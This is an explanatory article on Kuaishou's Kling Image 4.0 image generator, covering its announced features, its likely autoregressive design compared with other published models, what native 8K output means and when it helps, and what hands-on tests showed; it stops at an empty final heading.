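# Kling Image 4.0: Kuaishou's image generator with native 8K output

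## What did Kuaishou launch in November 2026?

Kling Image 4.0 is a model that generates images from written descriptions. The Chinese company Kuaishou released it under its Kling AI brand on the evening of Tuesday 17 November 2026, Beijing time. 温 (2026) reported the model live at 23:29 that night in *可灵AI全新一代图像创作模型Kling Image 4.0正式上线*, an article for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Kling's blog gives the date as 18 November; the announcement went up shortly before two in the morning.

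Kuaishou runs one of China's largest short-video apps. Its brand for generated video and images, Kling AI, started in June 2024 with a video model. By July 2025, Kling had more than 45 million creators worldwide, who had made over 200 million videos and 400 million images, according to the Shanghai government's *Video generation AI creating new niche* (2025). Images were therefore a large part of Kling's output well before this release, although it is known mainly for video.

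People can use the new model by typing a request in Creative Studio, Kling's online workspace. Companies and developers can also use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model. An online shop's catalogue system, for instance, could request a picture of each new product without anyone opening Kling's site. Kling released the API and the studio version at the same time, according to *可灵AI发布Kling Image 4.0图像模型 支持原生8K图像生成* (2026), a report from the newspaper Beijing Business Today reprinted by the finance site 东方财富网.

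### The announced features

Most of the specifications come from two company texts, the blog post *Meet Kling Image 4.0* (Kling AI, 2026) and the press release behind LiveNews.co.nz's *Kling AI Launches Kling Image 4.0 with Photographic Realism* (2026). *Kling launches Image 4.0 with native 8K generation* (Laguilles, 2026) adds the choice of resolutions. In the table, a prompt is a user's written request to the model, and a token is a unit of text, usually a piece of a word.

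| Feature | Announced figure | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output resolution | 2K, 4K or 8K | Laguilles |
| Images from one prompt | up to 10 | Kling AI |
| Text inside one image | up to 2,000 characters | Kling AI |
| Languages for that text | seven, with simplified and traditional Chinese as two | LiveNews.co.nz |
| Preset fonts | more than 70 | LiveNews.co.nz |
| Length of the prompt | up to 15,000 tokens | 东方财富网 |
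| Preset colour-grading styles | more than 110 | Kling AI |
| Long images | a whole product page or web layout in one picture | Kling AI |

Most of these figures are maximums. Users may request up to 2,000 characters of text in an image, but the limit doesn't show how many will be rendered correctly. Two thousand Chinese characters hold roughly as much as 1,200 English words, whereas 2,000 Latin letters and spaces come to about 330 words. The English press release and the Chinese news reports give the same figure, so if it applies to both scripts, a poster in Chinese can include several times as much content as one in English.

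The long images suit Chinese shopping sites, which often present a product in one very tall picture that shoppers scroll through to see photographs, selling points and specifications. 毕 (2026) tried the function with a photograph of a laptop in *首发实测Kling Image 4.0*, written for the technology outlet Zhidongxi, and the published page is 1,080 pixels wide and 10,249 pixels tall. Kling offers the same function for brand websites. It also says users can edit a page's text and pictures on separate layers, which would let a shop correct a price without regenerating the page.

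Users can also control style by choosing preset fonts and colour gradings, or by uploading a picture whose lettering or palette they want the model to follow. They can change the wording or font of text in an existing image.

### Who it is for, and what "production-grade delivery" means

Kling markets the model to everyday creators and to professionals in filmmaking, advertising, marketing and design. Its product pages suggest that it is also aimed at online shops. TechNode's *Kuaishou launches Kling Image 4.0 with native 8K generation* (2026) lists the intended uses as advertising, storyboards (drawn frames used to plan a scene before filming) and e-commerce design. The 8K output is meant for large displays, outdoor advertising and close cropping in post-production, since few people need that resolution on a phone screen.

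Kling writes in the press release that the model brings image generation "closer to production-grade delivery", where production means making a film, a campaign or a catalogue. *可灵AI发布全新Kling Image 4.0，AA榜单排名超越Nano Banana* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report that closely follows the company's wording, connects the phrase with rendering visually demanding pictures dependably and producing whole sets of material efficiently.

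A fuller explanation dates from October, when the same phrase accompanied the launch of Kling 4.0, a video generator with a nearly identical name. According to 杨 (2026), in *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*, an occasional stunning result is of limited use to professionals, who must reliably complete the shots on which a work's quality depends and then carry the generated material into the rest of production.

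On this reading, "production-grade" is a claim that the generator is reliable and fits with existing work. Both could be tested, for example by counting how many of a hundred requests yield a picture that an art director accepts unchanged, or by recording the hours of correction each picture needs. Kling's press release contains no such figures and sets no threshold that a picture would have to meet, so the phrase is best taken as a statement of Kling's aim.

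### Basic terms

A digital picture is a grid of coloured dots called pixels, and its resolution is the size of that grid. In the television standard, 4K means 3840 × 2160 pixels, or about 8.3 million, and 8K means 7680 × 4320, or about 33.2 million, four times as many. Image generators use these labels more loosely because a square or upright picture cannot have the dimensions of a television screen. Kling AI's *World's First Native 4K Image-to-Video AI* (2026) defines "native", for video, as the model calculating every pixel of the final frame during the initial generation. The alternative is upscaling, in which a second process enlarges a finished picture and estimates the missing detail.

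A prompt can be a few words or several pages. In *当 Kling Image 4.0 自己出设计方案，生图的门槛又变了！*, a hands-on test of 21 November by the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), the tester used a single sentence to ask for a complete long product page for an ordinary 5-yuan roast sweet potato, in the style of a product launch by a technology brand such as Apple.

The tester uploaded a photograph of a real sweet potato along with that sentence. The photograph is a reference image, a picture that accompanies the prompt and specifies something that is hard to describe in words, such as a face, the shape of a product, a style of lettering or an arrangement of figures. The picture doesn't have to be good. 毕 supplied a crude hand-drawn sketch of a bride walking towards the groom on her father's arm, and asked for a photograph of the same scene. Several references can also be used together. *Kling Image 3.0 Omni*,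 Kling AI's guide to an earlier model, describes using one group of pictures to define the style, characters and setting of a whole storyboard.

Tokens are the units a model processes. By a common rule of thumb, a token is three quarters of an English word, so a 15,000-token prompt would be about 11,000 words. Hardly anyone will type that much to get a picture, so the allowance is more useful for pasting in a film script, a company's design rules or a product's full specifications. An encoder can also turn a picture into tokens by dividing it into small patches and replacing each patch with a code that the network handles much like a piece of a word.

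Many well-known image generators, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. In training, developers mix each picture with random noise: noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise. When a is 1 the picture is clean, and when a is 0 only noise remains. The network receives the noisy picture and its caption and learns to estimate the noise. To create a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network and the prompt to estimate the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats this, often for tens of steps. All parts of the picture develop together, with broad shapes appearing early and fine texture late.

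Kling describes Image 4.0 as a "single autoregressive framework", which 毕 contrasts with the practice of joining a language model to a diffusion model. An autoregressive model generates a picture one token at a time, much as a chatbot generates a sentence, and each choice depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it. The probability of a picture made of tokens x₁ to xₙ is p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | x₁, prompt) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, prompt). Suppose, for illustration, that one token covers 16 × 16 pixels. A picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels then takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens, which a decoder turns into pixels. Larger pictures need longer sequences, and an early mistake can spread because later tokens depend on it. However, words and image patches can sit in one sequence, so a single network can process the prompt and generate the picture.

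### The evidence available

Kling's blog post and press release give the fullest account of the model, but they are advertising. LiveNews.co.nz printed the release with a notice that the issuer alone is responsible for its content. News coverage adds little independent information. 温 lists the same limits as the company, TechNode credits its short item to Leiphone, and Laguilles repeatedly attributes statements to Kling. These reports are good evidence of the launch date and of what the company promised, but they count as only one source on performance. They also count as one source for the claim that Kling is the first in the industry to offer native 8K images, which appears in both the press release and 杨's report on the image model.

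Hands-on tests are more informative, and two appeared within four days of the launch. 毕 tried portraits, landscapes, edits to a wedding photograph and a video game character, advertising posters, a magazine page with about 400 Chinese characters of body text, and ten-frame storyboards. 雷峰网 focused on portraits, posters with decorative lettering, the sweet potato page and a storyboard based on a film still. Both testers set their own tasks, published the pictures and reported faults along with praise. 毕 noticed wrong characters in densely set text, and 雷峰网 found some of the small print less clear than the headlines.

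These tests typically show one result per task, which the writer judges by eye. A single picture can prove that the model is able to produce a good result or that a flaw occurs, but not how often either happens, which one would need to know to assess a claim about dependable delivery.

Laguilles reports that Kling says its model ranks sixth on the image generator leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The ranking is based on blind votes, in which people choose between two pictures without knowing which model made each one. Blind voting removes the influence of brand names and draws on many judges, but it measures preference rather than accuracy. A voter may well prefer the more attractive of two posters without checking the spelling.

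Technical documentation could fill some of these gaps. A technical report typically describes a model's design, training and test results, a model card briefly covers its intended uses and known limitations, and a user guide explains its settings. Kling AI published the *Kling IMAGE 3.0 Model User Guide* for the previous version, but no guide to Image 4.0 has come to light, and on 21 November the menu of guides on Kling's website still covered only the 3.0 models. It is less clear whether a technical report or model card exists. Kling's press release and the news reports by TechNode and Laguilles mention neither, but developers sometimes publish such documents after launch. For now, the account of how the model works comes from Kling and from journalists who repeat its description.

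## How does Kling Image 4.0 turn a request into a picture?

Kling AI has disclosed only the outline of how Image 4.0 works. In its launch post, it calls the autoregressive design a "Native Unified Understanding and Generation Architecture". Its main technical claim is that one model now both interprets pictures and draws them, tasks for which developers have often used separate networks. Interpreting a picture means working out what it contains, such as who stands next to whom or what a sign says.

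毕 adds that the core is a single Transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. 毕 also says Kling has introduced planning and "agentic" abilities to improve results on complex tasks. Agentic software breaks a task into steps and carries them out without a person specifying each one. An image generator might settle on a layout before drawing, or check a draft and correct it, but it is unclear which of these Image 4.0 does.

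Some Chinese reports are more cautious about the architecture. 杨 writes that Kling is exploring how to merge understanding and generation in one system. 陈 (2026) treats "unified" as the company's own label in *可灵为何开始发力“图片”？*, an analysis for the technology outlet TMTPost. The caution is reasonable because outsiders can't inspect the model.

### From request to pixels

Autoregressive image models generally work in three stages, and Kling's probably does too. The program first converts the request into tokens. For example, a shop might upload a photograph of a red mug and write "put this mug on a wooden table, to the left of a lamp". The sentence becomes about fifteen text tokens and the photograph perhaps a thousand image tokens, all in one sequence.

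Inside the Transformer, each token is a list of numbers, which the network updates repeatedly using information from other tokens. This operation is called attention. For token i, the network scores how relevant every available token is, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and computes a weighted sum:

new information for token i = wᵢ₁ × v₁ + wᵢ₂ × v₂ + …

Here v₁ is the information held at token 1, and wᵢ₁ is the weight that token i gives it. While the model generates the patch where the mug's handle belongs, it might give large weights to the word "mug" and to the patches of the photograph that show the handle. The network learns in training which weights lead to good predictions.

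In the second stage, the model generates the tokens of the new picture in order. The product of probabilities introduced earlier has a compact form:

p(x) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, prompt)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together", and the vertical bar means "given". So the probability of a picture is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The NextStep team's *NextStep-1* (2025), a paper on an image model from the Chinese company StepFun, uses essentially the same formula for sequences of text and image tokens.

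A strip of sky three patches long, each either blue or grey, shows why the earlier tokens matter. The model might give blue a probability of 0.5 for the first patch, 0.8 for the second if the first is blue, and 0.9 for the third if both are blue. The probability of an entirely blue strip would then be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the model chose each patch independently, with a 0.5 chance of blue, that probability would be 0.125, and most strips would mix the two colours. The program picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give a different picture each time.

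Any joint probability can be split up this way, so the formula requires no assumptions about pictures. The quality of the result depends on how well the network estimates each factor.

Finally, a decoder converts the finished tokens into pixels. The tokens hold much less data than the picture, so the decoder has to reconstruct it using patterns learned in training. In NextStep-1, for example, a 256 × 256 picture has 196,608 colour values, but its 256 tokens contain 64 numbers each, or 16,384 in total, which is a twelfth as many. Very fine detail, such as the strokes of a small Chinese character, is most likely to be lost in this step.

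### What a shared sequence should improve

When a language model is joined to a separate image generator, the language model reads the request and passes the generator a rewritten prompt or a numerical summary. The generator can't use anything left out of that prompt or summary. If one Transformer processes everything, it can use every word of the request and every patch of the reference images when generating each image token. This should help most with long prompts. For example, a rule on the tenth page of a company's design guide that nothing may touch the logo is still available when the model draws the logo.

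This advantage is limited because many recent diffusion models also use attention to connect image patches with individual words of the prompt, instead of depending on one short summary. A network that has access to every word can still give some of them too little weight.

Spatial instructions are a good test because the model must connect words such as "left" with positions in the picture. Laguilles reports Kling's claim that the model can use reference images to work out spatial relationships, relative sizes and placement. The results from 毕's crude wedding sketch were encouraging, as the model recognised the main figures and their arrangement and added chairs, flowers and guests.

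陈 got a worse result from a text-only prompt. The prompt described an astronaut in a space station, drinking from a pouch held in her right hand, with a Chinese flag badge on her left arm, three floating drops of water and a round window. Kling's picture showed the pouch in the correct hand and a round window, but the badge was on the right arm, there were more than three drops, and the raised helmet visor was out of place. A unified architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that details will appear on the correct side or in the correct number.

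Edits should benefit too, because the original picture can be in the same sequence as the instruction to change it. OpenAI made this case 20 months before Kling's launch, when it built image generation into GPT-4o. OpenAI's *推出 4o 图像生成* (2025) explains that the model can use the pictures and text already in a conversation, which helps it keep a video game character consistent through several rounds of changes. OpenAI trained the model on online images and text together so that it would learn how pictures relate to language and to one another.

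雷峰网 used Kling to change the wording of a poster and add a second line of text, and found that the rest of the poster stayed the same. A shared sequence should make this possible, but users select the text they want to change, so Kling's software could instead be preserving everything outside the selection. In a larger edit, 毕 dressed a game character in Bruce Lee's yellow and black suit and replaced the character's sword with nunchaku. The new costume blended well with the scene, but some details were rough and some changes went too far.

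### Speed and accumulated errors

A basic autoregressive model generates one token at a time, so at 100 tokens a second, a picture of 4,096 tokens would take about 41 seconds. Attention adds more computation because it compares pairs of tokens. Doubling a picture's width and height gives four times as many tokens and about sixteen times as many pairs, which makes 8K output especially demanding.

Developers have found ways to speed up autoregressive models by generating many tokens at once. In next-scale prediction, for example, the model first generates a tiny, coarse version of the picture and then a series of finer ones, producing all the tokens of each version together. If the token grid doubles in width and height each round, from 1 × 1 to 64 × 64, the model needs seven rounds instead of 4,096, although it generates 5,461 tokens in total. *UniGen-AR* (2026) applies this method to image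 generation, editing and restoration, and reports a better balance of speed and quality than diffusion-based systems.

Another approach, discrete diffusion, starts with a sequence of masked or random tokens and fills in or corrects many of them in each round. *Emu3.5* (2025), a report on a unified model, describes a training stage called "Discrete Diffusion Adaptation".

Errors are harder to avoid than delays. In training, the network predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens of a real picture. When it generates a new picture, it predicts from its own earlier tokens, including any wrong ones, and it has had little training in recovering from them. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and *NextStep-1* lists it among the limitations of earlier autoregressive image models. If the model places an eye too low, it must either fit the rest of the face around that eye or produce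 a face whose parts don't match.

Even a low error rate matters over thousands of tokens. If each of 4,096 tokens had an independent one in 10,000 chance of a visible mistake, about a third of pictures would contain at least one (1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 0.34). This is only an illustration, because real mistakes aren't independent and many are harmless. A diffusion model has more chances to correct mistakes because it revises the whole picture at every step, although its broad composition is also hard to change in later steps.

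### How published models handle the same choices

Other developers have described their unified models in much more detail than Kling has. Their designs show what "autoregressive" can mean in practice, but Kling's design may differ from all of them.

One design choice is whether image tokens are discrete or continuous. A discrete token is an entry in a fixed list of codes. The encoder replaces each patch with the nearest code, like matching a colour to the closest pencil in a box, so some detail is lost. This approach is simple because the Transformer can predict image codes exactly as it predicts word pieces. *Emu3* (2024) describes a single Transformer, trained from scratch on discrete tokens for text, images and video, that outperformed SDXL, a well-known diffusion model, without using diffusion.

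A longer list of codes loses less detail but makes each choice harder. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) presents UniAR, a model that represents each code as a string of bits and predicts the bits in parallel. Sixteen yes-or-no predictions are then enough to pick one of 65,536 codes. UniAR uses the same tokenizer for understanding, generating and editing pictures, and a separate decoder turns the tokens into pixels.

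NextStep-1 uses continuous tokens, which are lists of numbers that the encoder doesn't round to a fixed code. Its Transformer has 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training, and StepFun built it from an existing language model, Qwen2.5-14B. The Transformer works through the picture patch by patch. For each patch it passes its output to a much smaller network of 157 million parameters, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into the patch. This method, flow matching, is closely related to diffusion. In training, the small network learns the direction in which to move a noisy patch so that it becomes clean, and the loss is the mean squared error between the predicted and correct directions. StepFun trains both parts together by minimising a weighted sum of the errors on text and images:

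total loss = λ_text × text loss + λ_visual × image loss

NextStep-1 scored 0.417 on OneIG-Bench, which covers prompt-following, text rendering, reasoning and style. Emu3 scored 0.311 and Janus-Pro, another autoregressive model, scored 0.267. The team considers NextStep-1's image–text alignment competitive with some diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. But they trained it on pictures of no more than about 512 × 512 pixels, so these results provide little evidence about image generation at very high resolutions.

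Tencent made a different choice for HunyuanImage 3.0. The same Transformer generates text and pictures, but only the text is autoregressive in the usual sense. It generates the picture by diffusion, removing noise from all the patches together. The Tencent Hunyuan team's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) still describes the model as unifying understanding and generation "within an autoregressive framework", wording very close to Kling's.

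Tencent combines the two methods by changing which tokens can exchange information. A text token can use only the tokens before it, as in a chatbot. An image token can also use every other token of the same picture, including later ones, so the top of the picture can adapt to the bottom. For each token, the model uses about 13 billion of its more than 80 billion parameters, because it activates only eight of its 64 specialised subnetworks, plus one that is always on. In Tencent's automatic and human evaluations, the model rivalled leading models of the time, including Seedream 4.0 and Nano Banana.

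DeepLearning.AI's *Refining Words in Pictures* describes GLM-Image, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that combines Transformer and diffusion architectures. One stage determines the layout and another fills in the details. The article reports that GLM-Image outperformed both open and proprietary competitors in text rendering. A model that uses diffusion can therefore render text accurately, so Kling's emphasis on text is weak evidence about its design.

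| Model | What the Transformer does | Role of diffusion or flow matching | Fit with the description of Kling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emu3 | predicts discrete image tokens in order | none | good |
| NextStep-1 | processes continuous patches in order | a small network draws each patch | good |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | generates all patches of a picture together | takes place inside the Transformer | possible |
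| GLM-Image | works alongside a diffusion stage | part of a two-stage design | poor |

The last column compares each design with the statements by Kling and 毕. Emu3, NextStep-1 and HunyuanImage 3.0 are each built around a single Transformer, and all three are labelled "autoregressive". 毕 contrasts Kling's approach with joining a language model to a diffusion model, which counts against a design like GLM-Image's but doesn't clearly exclude a small flow matching network or diffusion inside the Transformer. Emu3's fully discrete method fits Kling's phrase most literally, but the phrase alone isn't enough to establish which design Kling uses.

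### Planning before drawing

Published models also suggest what Kling's planning abilities might involve. HunyuanImage 3.0 can interpret a prompt, reason about it in text and write a more detailed description before generating the picture. Tencent trained it to do this with examples that pair a prompt with written reasoning and a finished image. For editing, the examples break a complicated instruction into simple operations. A request to turn a summer street into a winter one might be split into adding snow to the roofs, removing the leaves from the trees and putting coats on the pedestrians.

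*NextStep-1* measures how much such reasoning can help. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right numbers and positions, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.73 when the model first reasoned in text. On GenAI-Bench, it rose from 0.88 to 0.90 for basic prompts and from 0.67 to 0.74 for advanced ones. The reasoning helped more with difficult requests, which is also where Kuaishou says Kling's new abilities matter.

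Kling appeared to plan the sweet potato page. From one photograph and one sentence, it produced a brand name, a slogan, a story about the hills where the potato grew, and storage and reheating instructions. 雷峰网 warned that the origin and product details might be inaccurate. The model had no source for them beyond the request and its training, so a shop would have to check them all. Planning what each picture should show could also help Kling coordinate a set of images.

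None of this identifies the mechanism. Kuaishou may have trained the Transformer to write a plan in the same sequence as the picture, as Tencent did, or it may use a separate language model to rewrite the request first. Users would see a more detailed picture either way.

### What Kling has not disclosed

No parameter count for Image 4.0 appears to have been published. One would help outsiders estimate the cost of running the model, but if its design is like Tencent's, they would also need the number of parameters active at each step.

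Kling has apparently not described its image tokenizer either, including whether the tokens are discrete or continuous and how many pixels each one covers. Both choices affect speed and fine detail. If each token covered 32 × 32 pixels instead of 16 × 16, a picture would need only a quarter as many tokens, but each would have to represent four times as much of the picture. The order of generation is also unknown. Kling could generate a picture one patch at a time, one scale at a time or in some other sequence and still call the model autoregressive.

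Information about Kling's training data is also missing. Tencent, by contrast, reports that it started with over 10 billion images, discarded more than 55% of them and trained on nearly 5 billion. It filtered out images such as watermarked and AI-generated pictures, and added specialised collections of text-related images and graphic designs. Similar details from Kuaishou would help explain Kling's performance on posters and small print, and would show whether the company relied on images generated by other models.

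It is unknown whether any diffusion component remains, or what other networks support the Transformer. The aicatnews article *Kling-Omni Technical Report* summarizes Kling's report on an earlier video system, which had a language model that refined the user's prompt, a central generator and a separate super-resolution stage that restored fine detail. Image 4.0 could still use a prompt refiner, but a separate super-resolution stage would be harder to reconcile with Kling's claim that the model generates 8K pictures natively.

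## What does native 8K mean, and when does it help?

A native 8K file and one upscaled from a smaller picture have the same number of pixels, so the label "8K" doesn't distinguish them.

An 8K television frame has four times as many pixels as a 4K one, so a program that enlarges 4K to 8K has to estimate three in every four pixels, or about 24.9 million. The simplest programs average neighbouring pixels, so a new pixel between one with a brightness of 100 and one with 200 gets 150. The result is smooth but has no new detail. Super-resolution programs use neural networks trained on pairs of small and large pictures, so they can turn a soft brown area on someone's head into plausible strands of hair.

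Native models and upscalers both invent fine detail, such as the individual hairs in a generated portrait, but they work from different information. A native model can use the prompt, the reference images and the rest of the picture while it generates the hair, whereas an upscaler works mainly from the finished small picture. If a shop sign in the background of that small picture is only six pixels high, an upscaler can sharpen its strokes but can't recover the wording.

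*Transform Trained Transformer for Accelerating Native 4K Video Generation* (2025) similarly argues that the fine detail super-resolution adds to video often lacks meaning and improves only the apparent sharpness. Kling AI goes further in its guide to Image 3.0 Omni, which already offered direct 4K output, and promises richer textures and smoother colour transitions "that upscaling cannot replicate".

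Native generation isn't always better. *UltraFlash* (2026) describes a cascade, which generates a small picture and then continues the generation at a larger size. At 4K, the cascade was faster than a native model, SANA-4K, and had a better FID (Fréchet inception distance), a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones. The comparison is rough because the two systems differ in their underlying models and training data. It also leaves out ordinary super-resolution, which earlier research found to be weaker than cascades.

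"Native" has more than one meaning. For video, Kling AI calls output native if the model calculates every pixel during the initial generation. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *PixVerve*, a study of very large generated images, also expect the model to have trained on pictures of the target size. Kling hasn't described its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether Image 4.0 meets this stricter definition.

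### How large is a Kling 8K picture?

Kling's press release doesn't give pixel dimensions or aspect ratios for 8K output, and no other known source lists them. The television figures are therefore only an illustration.

For other shapes, "8K" could mean different sizes. A square picture with as many pixels as an 8K television frame would measure 5760 × 5760. If Kling instead fixed the longest side at 7680 pixels, the square would have 59 million pixels. Researchers often use 8192 × 8192, which is 67 million pixels, about twice as many as the television frame. Anyone who needs a particular print size should check the dimensions of a downloaded file before relying on the label.

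### Why very large pictures are hard to generate

The most obvious obstacle is computation. If one token covers 16 × 16 pixels, a 4K picture needs 240 × 135 = 32,400 tokens and an 8K picture needs 480 × 270 = 129,600. With full attention, the number of token pairs rises sixteenfold, from about 1.05 billion to 16.8 billion. An autoregressive model, in which each token attends only to earlier ones, has about half as many pairs at each size, so the ratio is the same.

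At the 100 tokens a second assumed earlier, generating those tokens one by one would take over five minutes at 4K and almost 22 minutes at 8K. A commercial service would probably need larger tokens, parallel generation or a form of attention that takes less compute.

Measured generation times rise similarly. Chen and colleagues retrained a version of FLUX.2, an image model from the German company Black Forest Labs, to produce very large pictures with full attention. On eight processors, it took over 100 seconds to generate a 4096 × 4096 picture and over 1,200 seconds for an 8192 × 8192 one, roughly twelve times as long for four times the pixels. At 8K, a quarter of one pass through the training pictures took more than 10,000 processor-hours.

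One way to reduce the computation is to let each token attend only to nearby tokens. The 8K grid in the example divides into 144 windows of 30 × 30 tokens, and attention within those windows needs about 117 million pairs instead of 16.8 billion. But a window containing someone's left eye then has no information about a right eye in another window. *UltraImageGen* (2025) deals with this by generating a small version of the whole picture alongside the large one to guide every window. The method was more than ten times as fast as full attention at 8K, and it did not need very large training pictures.

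Such training pictures are scarce. Chen and colleagues wanted a collection of pictures with at least 100 million pixels each. They gathered 300,316 candidates, including 5,000 generated by Google's Nano Banana Pro, and cut them to 122,866 by removing pictures that were blurred, badly exposed or short of detail. Few of the remaining pictures were large enough, so the team used super-resolution to double or quadruple the width and height of the rest. A further check for seams and distorted objects left 95,935. Tencent trained HunyuanImage 3.0 on about 50,000 times as many pictures of ordinary size.

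This makes the distinction between native and upscaled output less clear. A model trained on the *PixVerve* collection can generate every pixel itself, but it has learned much of its fine texture from upscaled images.

A third problem appears when a model generates images far larger than those it was trained on. The numbers that specify each token's position can fall outside the range the model has learned to handle, and the image may then contain repeated objects, distorted structures or blurred textures. *UltraFlux* traces the failures at 4K to a combination of these position numbers, the compression of images into tokens, and the training procedure. Fixing only one leaves much of the quality loss.

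### What happened when researchers tried 8K

*PixVerve* includes one of the few direct comparisons at 8192 × 8192, and the table shows five of its results. FID compares whole pictures after shrinking them to 299 × 299 pixels, about one pixel in 750, so it measures almost no fine detail. Patch FID compares small pieces of the pictures instead. Lower is better for both. For the prompt score, an AI model checks whether the requested objects are present, look right and are in the right places, and higher is better.

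| Model | How it reached 8K | FID | Patch FID | Prompt score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.2-klein | no retraining | 422.7 | 350.3 | 0.32 |
| FLUX.2-I (Full) | retraining with full attention | 197.7 | 66.6 | 0.42 |
| DemoFusion | a modified generation process, no retraining | 176.1 | 58.5 | 2.12 |
| L2P | no retraining | 140.4 | 87.2 | 6.39 |
| L2P-III | retraining on large patches of pixels | 134.6 | 133.5 | 5.50 |

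None of the five was best on every measure. DemoFusion's images were the most realistic when judged in small pieces, but they followed prompts poorly. The retrained FLUX.2 model failed at 8K, although it had been trained only very briefly at that size.

L2P-III took 70 seconds to generate an 8K picture on a single processor, compared with 58 seconds at 4K. It doubled the width of each patch from 64 to 128 pixels for 8K, so the Transformer handled 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches at both sizes. This limited the extra computation, but each patch had to represent four times as many pixels, and fine detail suffered. L2P-III had a worse patch FID than the original L2P, which had no training at 8K. A picture can be native 8K by the strict definition and still have less convincing detail than one from a model that never trained at that size.

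Results at 4096 × 4096 were much better. *UltraFlux*, trained on a million 4K pictures, had an FID of 121.3 and a prompt score of 8.53, compared with 167.2 and 5.38 for FLUX.2-klein without retraining.

*Diffusion-4K* (2025), another model trained directly at this size, scored 134.7 and 6.42. *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025), an extended account of that project, describes how the team fine-tuned existing diffusion models with wavelets, a mathematical tool that separates broad shapes from fine texture. The resulting model can inherit the original's gaps, such as scenes and objects it can't draw.

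These academic projects show that a good 4K model can't simply be set to a larger size. Their results don't predict the quality of Kling's pictures, since Kuaishou may have far more data and computing power.

### When the extra pixels are useful

Printing is the clearest use. At 300 pixels per inch, a common standard for handheld prints, an 8K picture measures 25.6 × 14.4 inches (about 65 × 37 cm), and a 4K picture about 33 × 18 cm. On an A2 poster, which is 59.4 × 42 cm, an 8K picture trimmed at the sides gives about 260 pixels per inch, and a 4K picture about 130. 杨 repeats Kling's promise that 8K prevents the blur and lost detail of ordinary pictures in fine printing, and these figures support that claim for posters read up close.

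For larger displays, the benefit depends on the viewing distance. A person with normal sight can distinguish details about one sixtieth of a degree apart. This gives a simple formula:

pixels per inch needed ≈ 87 ÷ viewing distance in metres

The eye can distinguish up to 290 pixels per inch at 30 cm, close to the printing standard, but only about 15 at 6 m. A 4K picture on a billboard 6.5 m wide spreads 3,840 pixels across 256 inches, or about 15 per inch. An 8K picture would have 30 per inch, but someone standing 6 m away would see hardly any difference.

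The same calculation works for any wide picture. 8K can look sharper than 4K only when the viewer's distance is less than 0.9 times the picture's width.

| Display | Width | 8K can look sharper than 4K from closer than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large print | 0.65 m | 0.6 m |
| 65-inch television | 1.44 m | 1.3 m |
| Exhibition wall | 3 m | 2.7 m |
| Billboard | 6.5 m | 5.8 m |

People with unusually sharp sight can benefit from 8K at slightly greater distances. Exhibition walls are a good use for 8K because visitors may walk right up to them. Most billboards are not a good use, although LiveNews.co.nz lists outdoor advertising among the model's uses. Digital billboards often can't display the extra pixels. For example, a 6.5 m wide screen with pixels 10 mm apart is only 650 pixels wide.

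Chen and colleagues defend very large pictures by citing an estimate that human vision can take in 576 million pixels across a 120-degree field. That figure is relevant to immersive displays that surround the viewer, but a 6.5 m billboard seen from 30 m away fills only about 12 degrees.

The extra pixels in an 8K picture are useful for cropping, whatever the final display. A crop that keeps half the width and half the height is still a full 4K picture, and one that keeps a quarter of each is 1920 × 1080, enough for an ordinary high-definition video frame. An agency could therefore generate one wide scene and crop a close-up of the product from it, instead of generating a second picture in which the product might look different.

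For a web page or a phone, 4K already has more pixels than most screens can show. An 8K picture takes up about 100 megabytes before compression, compared with 25 for 4K, so it is slower to store, send and edit. It makes sense to develop an idea at 2K and request 8K only for the final version if the model keeps the same composition when the resolution changes, which Kuaishou doesn't promise in Kling's launch material.

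Large pictures also benefit from detailed prompts. When Chen and colleagues replaced short descriptions with long ones at 4K, all three models they tested improved. For *Diffusion-4K*, the patch FID fell from 90.8 to 78.3. Kling accepts prompts of up to 15,000 tokens, which is more than enough to describe the background as well as the main subject.

### What the enlarged test pictures showed

The most relevant test of Kling's 8K output comes from 毕, who asked for a realistic portrait of a young Chinese woman with natural skin texture, fine hair and believable light, then enlarged the face and a leather garment. The eyes, hair and clothing each kept a distinct texture, with no blurring in the hair or clothing, and the skin kept natural changes of light and shade. In the full picture, however, both the woman and her surroundings still looked slightly unrealistic.

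毕 also generated landscapes, including a misty valley, a sunrise over snowy mountains and a desert sunset, and asked the model to follow the lighting style of photographer 李学亮. The mist, ridges and sky blended naturally, and 毕 judged the pictures close to real landscape photography. The article doesn't include enlarged sections of these pictures, so they are better evidence of how the model handles light than of its 8K detail.

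Readers can't check much of this. The article shows the portrait at 1,060 × 1,416 pixels, less than 5% of the pixels in an 8K television frame, and puts the enlarged sections together in one image 1,080 pixels wide. 毕 doesn't compare the enlarged sections with a 4K version of the same portrait or with an upscaled one. The test therefore supports the claim that Kling's large pictures hold up when enlarged, but it doesn't show that native generation is the reason.

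雷峰网 also found the skin texture and outdoor light in Kling's portraits close to real photography, without reporting an enlargement test.

Extra pixels also don't correct mistakes in a picture. The astronaut that Kling drew with a flag badge on the wrong arm would still have it there at 8K, in sharper detail. For a shop, convincing detail can even be a risk. If the model invents neat stitching on a shoe with glued seams, a customer who zooms in will be misled. Someone should compare the enlarged picture with the real object before publishing it.

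### How to test whether the detail is native

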